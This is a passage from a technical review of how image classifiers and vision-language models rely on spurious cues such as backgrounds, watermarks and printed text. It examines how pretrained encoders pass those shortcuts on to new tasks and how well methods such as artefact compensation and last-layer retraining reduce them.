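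One version places each object on a background from another picture of the same category, and a second uses a background from a randomly chosen category. Both versions have the same rough edges and leftover traces of the original scene, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a mismatched background.

| Model and training data | Background of the same category | Random background | Difference |
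|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| MobileNet-v3s, ImageNet | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50, nine categories only | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was 96.2% accurate on unaltered pictures. It lost about 14 points when the object was pasted onto another background of the same category, and only 6 more when the background's category was random. Most of the loss therefore came from cutting and pasting, so measuring the effect of the background requires comparing the two pasted versions. Comparing random backgrounds with the original pictures would overstate that effect.

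The same caution applies to the finding that models need the background for about 35% of the pictures. Xiao and colleagues counted a picture if a model classified the original correctly but got the version with a random background wrong. The pasting or a misleading new background could have caused the error, so the share of pictures in which the object alone would not have been enough is probably lower than 35%.

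Backgrounds carry a lot of information. Models trained on pictures with the object removed recognised the category 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy came from the size of the gap the object left, since a model trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the pictures without objects.

The researchers also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the model answer with the background's category. This figure depends on how many backgrounds they tried. A single background from an insect picture gives stronger evidence, because it made the model label up to 52% of the objects from other categories as "insect".

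It is less clear what makes a model ignore the background. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was less affected than the one trained on the nine categories, perhaps because telling 1,000 classes apart requires more attention to the object. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training on finer categories, but the difference shrank by only 2.3 points. Adding more training pictures had no noticeable effect. Training on pictures with random backgrounds did work, raising accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowering it on the originals.

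More accurate models were better at predicting the category from the background, and also less likely to be misled by it. They had evidently become better at using both the background and the object itself.

### Removing the object

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Hard ImageNet*, remove the labelled object and leave the background unchanged. They chose the 15 classes for which people had judged all five neurons examined in the Salient ImageNet studies to be spurious, among them "dog sled", "ski", "snorkel", "hockey puck", "balance beam" and "howler monkey". Workers outlined the labelled object in 19,097 training and 750 validation pictures, with five outlines for each validation picture.

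The researchers then hid the object by painting it grey, which leaves its outline visible, by covering the rectangle around it with grey, or by filling that rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the picture. The table shows how often models still gave the original label. The models' last layer had been retrained to choose among the 15 classes, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

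| Model | Object visible | Object grey | Rectangle grey | Rectangle filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, a small transformer | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

These figures overstate the problem, because a model that has to choose among 15 classes can hardly do better than "dog sled" for a team of dogs in the snow. Keeping all 1,000 classes makes the test more demanding, since the model could then name the dogs instead. The original DeiT still gave the missing object's label more than half the time under all three methods. This happened several times less often on a comparison set of 20 more typical classes.

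In many of the tests, adding noise to the background lowered accuracy more than adding noise to the object. In Singla and Feizi's earlier experiment, adding noise to the other keys of a keyboard lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on "space bar" by 46 points.

Most of these objects are small, thin or away from the centre, and the standard test crop sometimes removes them. *Corner Cases* found that, across ImageNet, background cues were stronger in pictures where the object was smaller. Surroundings can also stand in for larger objects. Howler monkeys, for example, are fairly large and central in their pictures, but people usually photograph them from below among leaves and branches, which are easy to recognise.

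The hockey puck is the extreme case. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the model labelled all 75 of their pictures without a puck as "puck". Even in the validation pictures the puck is often tiny or invisible, so a model can score well by recognising players and the edge of the rink. They conclude that the model never learned the puck itself.

### Where newer models stand

Many newer systems combine a vision encoder with a language model to answer questions about a picture. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested five of them, including Qwen 3.5, released in 2026. They used GPT-4 to list cues that often appear with an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and a detection program to rank pictures by how clearly they showed each cue. They then asked each model, in three wordings, whether it could see the object, and compared its answers for the 50 highest-ranked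 and 50 lowest-ranked pictures. For each class, they reported the cue with the largest effect.

The table shows how often models answered yes. The first two columns use Hard ImageNet pictures that contain the object. The last two use pictures without it, for the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3% | 93.4% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
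| Qwen 3.5 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 93.1% | 78.1% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 96.0% | 82.8% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 82.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent, and they wrongly reported an object at least nine times as often when it was present. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for birds in general was a feeder. Most answers were still correct, even when the cue was present and the object was not.

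Choosing the strongest cue for each class makes the differences look larger, because some cues will rank highest partly by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that chance could not explain them. Pictures without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual viewpoint. The table shows that a model from 2026 still has the problem. The researchers warn against using the figures to rank models, so the table does not show that Qwen 3.5 is worse than its predecessor.

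In another test, they removed the patches that covered the object before the picture reached the vision encoder. Qwen2-VL still reported that the missing object was present in 50.2% of the Hard ImageNet pictures with strong cues and 37.2% of those with weak cues. It did so 6.6% of the time on a completely black picture. Pictures with patches removed are unlike anything in training, and the gap may hint at the object's shape, so the difference between strong and weak cues is more informative than the high rates.

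Part of the problem lies in Qwen2-VL's encoder. Simple classifiers trained only on the encoder's features showed a difference of about 6 points between pictures with strong and weak cues, close to the difference for the full model.

Four of the five models have 7 to 11 billion parameters, and the fifth is the small version of GPT-4o. The largest models of 2026 may do better. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the scene becomes less related in meaning to the object, and uses objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds as controls.

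### Is it wrong to use context?

People use context too. Xiao and colleagues point out that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted, and Neuhaus and colleagues agree that a spurious feature is not harmful merely because a model uses it. A small blur beside a feeder is more likely to be a hummingbird than the same blur above a car park. A model that ignored the feeder would lose useful evidence, which may be why models trained with random backgrounds are less accurate on ordinary pictures.

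But the feeder is useful to a person because it helps them interpret the blur. Once the feeder is clearly empty, it is no longer a reason to say that the picture shows a bird, and a visible bee should outweigh anything the feeder suggests. The cue-only test doesn't count the use of context to interpret an unclear object, only cases in which the cue has replaced or overridden the object.

Some wrong labels may also be defensible because a classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 labels. ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so "hummingbird" may be the most sensible answer available for an empty one. This is a fair objection to counting wrong labels, including in Hard ImageNet. But it doesn't excuse the bee or the fountain, since the correct label was available for both, or explain why some models give a flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than a real flagpole. It also doesn't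 apply to the multimodal models, which could have answered no.

Some cases are arguable. A flag in the wind is good evidence of a pole just outside the frame, and a person asked about the scene might well mention it. ImageNet's annotators had to judge only whether the picture contained the object, and by that standard "flagpole" is wrong, though it may be right for someone who wants to find places where flags fly.

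## What do pretrained models carry over to new tasks?

Engineers who reuse a network trained on ImageNet keep most of its layers, including any that respond to watermarks. A classifier built on those layers can react to a watermark even if it was trained on pictures without any. Encoders trained on captioned web pictures seem to depend less on the marks found in ImageNet, but words in a picture can mislead them.

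### How a new classifier inherits an artefact

Suppose that ImageNet training has produced a neuron that responds to Chinese characters, because watermarks containing them helped the network recognise cartons. An engineer then trains a new last layer, a linear probe, to tell kettles from teapots. None of the new pictures has a watermark, but the neuron also responds faintly to other fine lines, and its activity happens to average 0.4 on kettles and 0.2 on teapots. Because of this small difference, the probe learns a weight of 1 for the neuron in its "kettle" score.

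The neuron adds only a few tenths to the kettle score on pictures without watermarks. If a watermark raises the neuron's activity to 6, it adds 6 to the score, which is enough to make the model label a teapot as a kettle even when the teapot score was ahead by 5. The engineer's test pictures would not reveal the problem, because they have no watermarks either.

A neuron that never activated on the new pictures would probably do less harm. Training changes a weight only when its input is active, so the neuron's weight in the new layer would stay close to its random starting value, which is usually small.

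If the engineer fine-tunes the whole network, the old weights themselves can survive. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. It has weights w and gives a picture x the probability σ(w · x), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a picture with label y, which is 0 or 1, a training step of size η changes the weights to:

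w − η (σ(w · x) − y) x

Each training step on a picture with feature vector x changes the classifier's weights w by a multiple of x. Let v be the direction that represents the mark. If v · x = 0 for every new picture, training never changes w · v, and the classifier keeps its old response to the mark. For example, suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 4, and only the mark activates the third input. Training on pictures without the mark can change the first two weights, but the third stays at 4.

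Directions like this always exist when there are fewer new pictures than input values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, more than the number of pictures in many small datasets. But real networks are not linear, and ordinary pictures contain lines that resemble the strokes of a watermark. The usual penalty on large weights would also slowly shrink the weight of 4. The argument explains why a response to a mark can survive but gives no estimate of how much of it will.

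### Which ImageNet classes respond to watermarks

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the transformers ViT and BEiT. They took a public sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. If the sample is typical, about 2,600 of the training images have such watermarks, but a count of two is too small for a good estimate, and the true number could be anywhere from a few hundred to about nine thousand.

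They made four marked versions of each picture, with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or Arabic numerals. Each mark was a random string of seven symbols. For the three writing systems, the symbols came from the 20 most common characters. The researchers placed each string at a random position where all of it was visible. Because the strings were random, a network could respond to their appearance but not their meaning.

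For each network and class, they calculated the AUC, here A, for separating marked pictures from clean ones by the logit. A value near 1 means that the mark raises the logit reliably, and a value near 0 means that it lowers it reliably. A second measure treats both directions alike:

d = max(A, 1 − A)

Chinese marks stood out from the other three kinds. Earlier studies had linked them to "carton", but "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded, and the logits of some other classes reliably fell. The classes that responded most to the other scripts were things that normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Bykov and colleagues therefore treat the response to Chinese marks as a Clever Hans effect, but not the response to other text.

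Shops sell monitors, brooms, aprons and safes, so the training pictures for these classes may have sellers' watermarks, as those for cartons do. Bykov and colleagues show examples of watermarked training pictures but do not count them by class. The size of the marks may also matter. All the strings had a font size of 30, and Chinese characters are usually about as wide as they are tall, so seven of them would span about 210 of the picture's 224 pixels. Latin letters and numerals are narrower, so the Chinese marks covered more of the picture, but this alone would not explain why they made it look more like a safe.

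Nearly all the networks had logits that were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, 285 of the 1,000 logits were sensitive. All the logits are weighted sums of the same features, so one feature that responds strongly to watermarks can affect hundreds of them, including logits for classes without watermarked pictures.

A mark can also raise the "broom" logit on every picture without changing the network's answer, if that logit stays far below the highest one.

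### From ImageNet to Caltech-256

Engineers reuse the layer before the logits for new tasks, and Bykov and colleagues also found sensitive neurons in that layer. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had several with a d above 0.95.

To test how such neurons affect a new classifier, they froze DenseNet-161 and trained a new linear layer on Caltech-256, an older collection of object photographs in 256 classes. The network turns each picture into about 2,200 features. They ranked these features by d for Chinese marks, left out the most sensitive ones and retrained the new layer. They did this for nine shares, from 0.5% to 50% of the features.

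With all the features included, some of the new logits responded strongly to Chinese marks. Leaving out the top 0.5% of features (about 11) considerably reduced this response. Leaving out up to 10% (about 220) also reduced it, without a significant loss of accuracy. The remaining features probably overlap enough with the missing ones to make up for them.

The response shrank when the researchers removed the neurons that detect the marks, which is good evidence that the new classifier inherited it from the encoder. However, they tried only one network and one new task, and ranked the features with the same kind of mark they were trying to suppress, so dropping those 11 features might have no effect on the response to a grey border. They also measured changes in logits, so the experiment does not show how many Caltech pictures the classifier would get wrong because of a watermark.

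### A yellow square on the dogs

To compare networks trained with and without an artefact, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes, leaving the labels unchanged. They trained one ResNet-18 on this version and another on the original, then adapted both to smaller datasets without yellow squares.

Finally, they added the square to test pictures and measured how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one:

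P(wrong with the square | right without it)

A square can cause errors in any network, for example by covering part of the object, so the evidence for inheritance is the difference between the two networks.

| How they adapted the network | New training pictures without squares | New training pictures with squares spread evenly over the classes |
|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | The square caused extra errors | Some of the effect remained |
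| Fine-tuning of all layers | It caused extra errors, but fewer | The effect disappeared |

The last column shows the results from when the researchers tried to correct the problem by making the square useless as evidence in the new task. With frozen features, the new layer can only change how much weight each feature gets. If the square affects features that the classifier also needs to recognise objects, the layer cannot ignore the square without losing those features. Fine-tuning can also change the features themselves.

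Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it. After adaptation, the square's effect had no clear relationship to the number of marked pictures. One possible reason, suggested by the kettle example, is that once a feature responds to a mark, its weight in the new task depends on the new pictures. A mark that is rare in ImageNet could therefore still matter to someone who reuses the encoder.

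The fine-tuning results may overstate how well artefacts survive. Salman and colleagues also adapted several other types of network to CIFAR-10. The effect appeared consistently with frozen features, but after full fine-tuning, all of these networks were less affected than ResNet-18.

### Inheritance without planted marks

A planted square is much simpler than most features that correlate with a label, so Salman and colleagues also tested natural features. They trained a network on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal, all without people. The network was still biased towards predicting "dog" when a person was in the picture, whether they retrained all the layers or only the last one.

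In another experiment, a network learned to tell old faces from young ones in a collection with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. After it was adapted to a set containing only women, half of them old, the network still tended to label men as old. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the set did not remove the bias. The paper describes this set as half men in one place and 20% men in another, so it is unclear how strong the attempted correction was.

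For ImageNet itself, they overlaid the CIFAR-10 test pictures with either a yellow circle, which ImageNet networks associate with "tennis ball", or a wire mesh, which those networks associate with "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has neither class, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 still spread its predictions almost evenly over the ten classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet predicted one class far more often than the others, even after full fine-tuning.

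The mesh pattern is a real feature of chain-link fences, so it is not an artefact in ImageNet. It is irrelevant to the new task but still affects the network's output. A pretrained network can therefore bring a shortcut to a new task even if the original dataset had no artefacts.

### Encoders that learn without class labels

Many encoders now learn from captions or pictures alone, so they cannot learn to link a watermark to an ImageNet label in the usual way. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, which learns from captions, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from altered copies of the same picture. The figures here are from the preprint of the study, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

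The researchers used a method called BiLRP, which explains why an encoder treats two pictures as similar. The similarity of pictures x and x′ is a sum over the encoder's features:

similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

Here Φₖ(x) is the value of feature k for picture x. For each feature, BiLRP makes a heat map of each picture and multiplies every value in one map by every value in the other. It then adds up the products across features. A high total for two regions means that together they make the pictures similar. The method needs no class labels, and nobody has to suspect an artefact beforehand.

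For two pictures of garbage trucks, much of the similarity CLIP computed came from a logo in the lower left corner of each, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three models relied on people in the pictures and hardly responded to the fish.

The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features, some to tell apart 8 ImageNet classes of trucks and vans, and others to tell apart 16 classes of fish. They tested the truck classifiers again with a logo on every picture, and the fish classifiers only on pictures that included people, so the presence of a logo or a person no longer helped to identify the class. All four networks in the table are versions of ResNet-50.

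| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points when every truck had a logo. The percentages fit a test set of 400 pictures, so correct answers fell from 340 to 322. The other three networks lost between 0 and 0.6 points on the same pictures, so the logo is unlikely to have just covered something important. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, which supports their explanation that CLIP was relying on text.

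The fish evidence is less direct because the two columns contain different pictures. Pictures with people might be harder for other reasons, and the supervised network also lost 2.0 points on them. But Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, which is difficult to explain by harder pictures alone.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the way the encoders learn. CLIP's training encourages it to detect text, because text in a picture often helps to identify its caption. They attribute the effects in SimCLR and Barlow Twins to random cropping. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops, so the encoder can match the crops without representing the fish. The comparison with the supervised network supports their conclusion, since all three learned from ImageNet's pictures. CLIP's result is harder to interpret because its pictures and its training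 method both differed from the supervised network's.

### When the new data supply the link

An encoder may make a mark easy to detect without linking it to any class. Training on the new data can then create that link. Kauffmann and colleagues give an example with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions.

A classifier for COVID-19 was trained on chest X-rays from two collections. All 272 positive training images came from a collection on GitHub, which also supplied 168 negative ones. The other 2,552 negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Since 62% of the GitHub images were positive and none of the NIH images were, anything that revealed an image's source was strong evidence about the diagnosis.

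The classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the negative ones as COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented positive images as similar because of text printed on them.

The test set contained only 25 negative images from GitHub, so the 40% amounts to about ten images. The two collections also differed in ways other than their text. Still, the example shows how an encoder that represents text strongly can make a bad correlation in a small dataset easier to learn.

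Changes in image processing can also affect pretrained features. PatchCore finds faulty products by comparing their features, taken from a pretrained network, with those of good products. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on average across five types of product when the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images. The new method smoothed away fine pixel noise that had influenced the features. Blurring the input, which suppresses such noise, raised the score to 0.96 after the switch.

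### Reading a word is different from recognising a mark

CLIP learns from captions, so it can connect the written word "husky" with pictures of huskies. If someone writes the word on a picture of a cat, CLIP may represent the picture as more like a husky. An ImageNet network that labels a watermarked hen "carton" makes a different mistake, because it has learned what the watermark looks like and can respond to it without reading it. A mark can also cause errors just by covering part of the picture.

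| Cause of the error | What it depends on | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the word | What the word means | Replace "husky" with "tractor" and see whether the answer follows |
| The model links a kind of mark with a class | What the mark looks like | Change the characters but keep the script and size; the answer should stay the same |
| The mark covers part of the picture | Where the mark is and how much it hides | Scramble the strokes; the damage should stay about the same |

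Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, tested how words in pictures affect three frozen encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with captions, while DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. The researchers trained a small classifier on each encoder to recognise ten ImageNet classes, including cats, huskies, goldfish and churches. They then laid half-transparent words over the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell.

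| Picture and word | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with the word "husky" | −42 points | −16 points | 0 |
| Goldfish with the word "church" | −24 points | −12 points | 0 |

These effects are large. With 50 test pictures per class, CLIP's classifier got 21 more cat pictures wrong with the word than without it. But the researchers chose these two pairs because the words were especially damaging, so the figures do not describe the effect of an average word.

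They also deliberately strengthened the association by training the classifiers on pictures with the name of the correct class written over them, such as "husky" on pictures of huskies. The classifiers could learn to rely on the word if the encoder's features represented it. The results therefore combine what CLIP had learned from captions with a shortcut the researchers planted. Training the same classifiers on pictures without words would show how much of the effect comes from CLIP alone.

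DINOv2's classifier was trained the same way, but the words did not lower its accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 never learned to pay attention to text because it was not trained on captions. This is plausible, but DINOv2 may also represent these easy objects so clearly that its classifier had little need to rely on the words. The CLIP encoder was also larger than the other two. And with only 50 pictures per class, a real drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

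The result also does not show that DINOv2 ignores watermarks in general. An encoder that cannot read "husky" could still have a feature for Chinese characters or a seller's logo. Bykov and colleagues' random strings would test this better.

### Does more pretraining data help?

A larger collection does not weaken a shortcut if it has the same proportions as the smaller one. If a watermark is 500 times as common on cartons as on anything else, collecting ten times as many pictures from the same websites leaves that ratio at 500. If the new pictures instead show the watermark on many other things and the ratio falls to 10, the watermark should add only about 2.3 to the carton logit instead of 6.2.

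Pretraining on web images seems to reduce a model's reliance on ImageNet's artefacts, but not eliminate it. On ImageNet-W, CLIP linked the watermark with cartons far less than ResNet-50 did, but it still recognised a few more cartons with the watermark than without it.

Learning from captions can also create new problems. In Kauffmann and colleagues' test with trucks, the logo harmed CLIP's performance more than that of a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Ramos and colleagues found that vision-language encoders are also especially sensitive to traces of JPEG compression. Self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to these traces, but two of them, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, had trouble with fish in pictures that also showed people.

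*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither larger models nor self-supervised training solves the problem by itself. It cites studies of large models for examining tissue samples, which found that the models' features recorded which scanner and laboratory had produced an image. The paper shares two authors with Kauffmann and colleagues' work, so it is not an independent assessment of their findings, but the tissue models add examples from a different field.

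Comparing CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 cannot isolate the effect of dataset size, because the models also differ in their training images, training methods and network designs. The results do show that an encoder's training method affects which marks in an image it responds to. CLIP may therefore be a better choice than an ImageNet network for images with sellers' watermarks, but a worse one for images with misleading words.

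## Can the influence of artefacts be removed?

Researchers can make a model much less sensitive to an artefact they have identified, such as the Chinese text on ImageNet's cartons. However, weakening one shortcut can strengthen another, and a repaired model could pass some tests even if the repair had removed the wrong feature.

| Remedy | What someone has to know first | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
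| Delete the marked images | Which images have the mark | The whole network, from the start |
| Add the mark to all classes | What the mark looks like | Fine-tuning |
| Edit the features | Some images with the mark and some without | Only a linear classifier to find the mark's direction |
| Retrain the last layer | Which images have the mark, or how to alter it | The last layer |

### Deleting images

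Deleting images that contain an artefact also deletes good pictures of the object. The 90 watermarked pictures of green apples make up about 7% of that class's training images, and pictures showing all or part of a feeder make up about 30% of the hummingbird class. Anders and colleagues add that retraining a large network may be very expensive.

The list of marked images also has to be nearly complete. In the invented bucket example, 130 of 1,300 bucket pictures had a watermark that was 500 times as common there as in any other class. Deleting 100 of them leaves 30, which is 2.5% of the remaining bucket pictures. The watermark is still 125 times as common among buckets as in any other class, so it adds 4.8 to the bucket logit instead of 6.2.

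Even deleting every watermark from the training images only removes the link between watermarks and the label. It doesn't train the model to ignore watermarks, so an unfamiliar one could still cause errors by covering part of an object.

### Adding the artefact to every class

The opposite approach is to make the watermark common in every class. If someone adds it to a random fifth of the pictures in each class, 28% of buckets and about 20% of everything else will have it. The ratio between these rates falls from 500 to 1.4, and the watermark adds only about 0.3 to the bucket logit.

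Anders and colleagues call this augmentative Class Artifact Compensation. For a mark with a fixed appearance, they copy it from an affected picture and blend it into others:

h(x) = a × x + (1 − a) × z

Here x is a pixel of the picture, z is the corresponding pixel of the mark, and a is the share of the original picture that shows through. The network then continues training on the altered pictures with their original labels.

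Some of the original networks were only about 10% accurate when every test digit had the artefact's colour. After further training with a fifth of the digits in every class coloured, all the networks did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones, with about 99% accuracy.

For ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned VGG16 on 100 classes for ten passes through the training data. They fine-tuned a second copy the same way but without added marks, then compared the two on validation pictures that all had the mark.

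| Artefact | Gain in accuracy on marked pictures |
|---|---|
| Chinese text across cartons | Clear |
| Outlines of jigsaw pieces | Clear |
| Mannequin heads with stoles | Slight |
| Watermark on garbage trucks | Very slight at most |
| Alibaba watermark on cartons | None visible |
| Rounded corners on pictures of stoles | None visible |

Accuracy on unmarked pictures did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

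The last three marks did little damage even without a repair, so those results don't show that the method failed. The Alibaba watermark appears in many classes, which makes it a weak cue for cartons, and random crops often remove it because it is small and near a corner. Only a few pictures of stoles have rounded corners. On garbage trucks, attribution maps showed that the repaired network relied less on the watermark. The watermark may have supported the right answer there without being strong enough to change the answer for other objects.

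Even the clear gains may not extend to other sellers' marks. The researchers inserted the same copy of a mark in training and testing, so the network may have learned to ignore only that text.

### Editing the features

Projective Class Artifact Compensation leaves the network's weights alone and inserts an extra step after one layer:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the picture's feature vector at that layer, v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average feature vector of unmarked pictures. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product vvᵀx is the part of x that lies along v. The formula replaces that part with its average value for unmarked pictures and keeps everything perpendicular to v.

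Take again the two-dimensional classifier with the score −x + 3y, where a positive score means class B. It mistook a marked B at (4, 1) for an A, with a score of −1. Let v = (1, 0), the direction of the mark, and let z = (0, −1), the average unmarked A. The formula sets the first coordinate to 0 and keeps the second:

h(4, 1) = (0, 1) + (0, 0) = (0, 1)

The score is now 3, so the answer is B. An unmarked B at (0, 1) stays where it was.

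This takes almost no computing time, but it assumes that nothing else the network needs lies along v. It also doesn't let the network learn better evidence to replace what was removed. Bykov and colleagues used a cruder version of the same idea, dropping whole features that respond to watermarks.

Anders and colleagues also used the formula to add artefacts. If z is the average of the marked pictures, the formula moves any picture towards the artefact, and the later layers can then learn to ignore it. This suits artefacts such as mannequin heads, which have no fixed shape or position to copy. The method worked best at a deep layer for mannequin heads and at the input for jigsaw outlines.

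### A test that is partly circular

To test these feature repairs on ImageNet, the researchers mixed the direction v into the features of clean pictures. At one layer, this lowered the average logit of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the logit for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The logits are scaled so that the largest for each picture has size 1. With the projection applied, the values were 0.87 and 0.11, close to their original values.

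But the projection cancels anything added along v, whether v represents mannequin heads or something else, because (I − vvᵀ)v = 0. Attribution maps showed that at this layer v responded to the stole as well as to the mannequin's head, so the repair was less precise than it appeared from the logits.

The problem is clearer in a test on skin photographs, from a dataset in which coloured plasters appear beside harmless moles. The researchers looked for a direction that represents the plasters but found no meaningful one at the input layer. Adding the direction they obtained there still lowered the average probability of the right class from 0.97 to 0.38, and the projection still brought it back to 0.83.

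Anders and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and use attribution maps as a second check. A more direct test would use photographs of mannequin heads without stoles, none of which had been used to find the direction.

### Reading a concept and writing it

A single direction may also be the wrong tool. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use two for each concept. The decoding direction w reads how strongly a concept is present, and the encoding direction s is the direction in which the features move when the concept gets stronger. In the simplest version of their model, a feature vector is:

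x = αs + βd

Here α is the strength of the concept and βd is everything else. To read α correctly, w has to ignore d and respond to s, so w · d = 0 and w · s = 1. The researchers then estimate s from the readings r = w · x:

s = cov(x, r) / var(r)

This gives the average change in each feature when the reading rises by 1.

Suppose s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). Then w = (1, −1) meets both conditions. A picture with α = 2 and β = 1 lies at (3, 1), and its reading is 3 − 1 = 2, which equals α. Subtracting 2s leaves the rest of the picture, (1, 1), unchanged. Projecting out w instead leaves (2, 2), so the reading is zero but the rest of the picture appears twice as strong. A concept direction trained to separate marked pictures from unmarked ones is a decoding direction, so the projection in Class Artifact Compensation can have this side effect.

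Doumanoglou and colleagues learned such pairs for five networks, three of them trained on ImageNet, without telling the method which concepts to look for. For most of the networks, they used Broden, a collection of about 63,000 pictures, and they used its labels only to name and score the results. To check the pairs, they altered pictures to raise a decoding direction's reading and recorded which way the features moved. They report this check for two networks, in which about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that movement, where 1 would mean the same direction.

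The concepts were also easier to name than those from older methods, though this depended on the network. In one comparison on Inception-v3, the new detectors had an average precision score of 0.89, against 0.60 for the better of two older methods. There was no clear difference on VGG16, the network used in the ImageNet repairs above. Doumanoglou and colleagues demonstrate correcting a model's mistakes only in what they call a toy setting, so the pairs have not yet been shown to work on a watermark in ImageNet.

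### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR, freezes the encoder and trains a new last layer that gives more weight to rare combinations, such as cartons without a watermark. This takes little compute, but someone has to record which pictures have the mark. Bender and colleagues also point out that a rare group may contain too few pictures to represent its variety, and that each additional cue splits the data into smaller groups.

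Li and colleagues built a dataset, UrbanCars, to study models that face two cues at once. The model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. They pasted cut-out cars onto photographed backgrounds and put another object to the right of each car. An alley or a fire hydrant suggests an urban car, and a forest road or a cow suggests a country car.

In the training set, the background and the extra object each match the label in 95% of the pictures, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in only 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

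The table compares standard training with DFR and Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do better on whichever group it handles worst. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue points to the wrong class.

| Method | Cues labelled in training | Accuracy with the training proportions | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
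| Standard | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

With standard training, accuracy was only 28.4% when both the background and the object were misleading, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Group DRO with background labels nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background, but more than doubled the drop caused by a misleading object. Using object labels instead had the reverse effect. DFR showed the same pattern more weakly.

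A likely reason is that each cue alone multiplies the odds of the right class by 19 (95 to 5). When a method stops the network from using the background, the network predicts its training labels with less confidence. Training then reduces the remaining error by giving more weight to other cues that predict the label, and the extra object is easier to learn than the shape of the car. Li and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis to later work.

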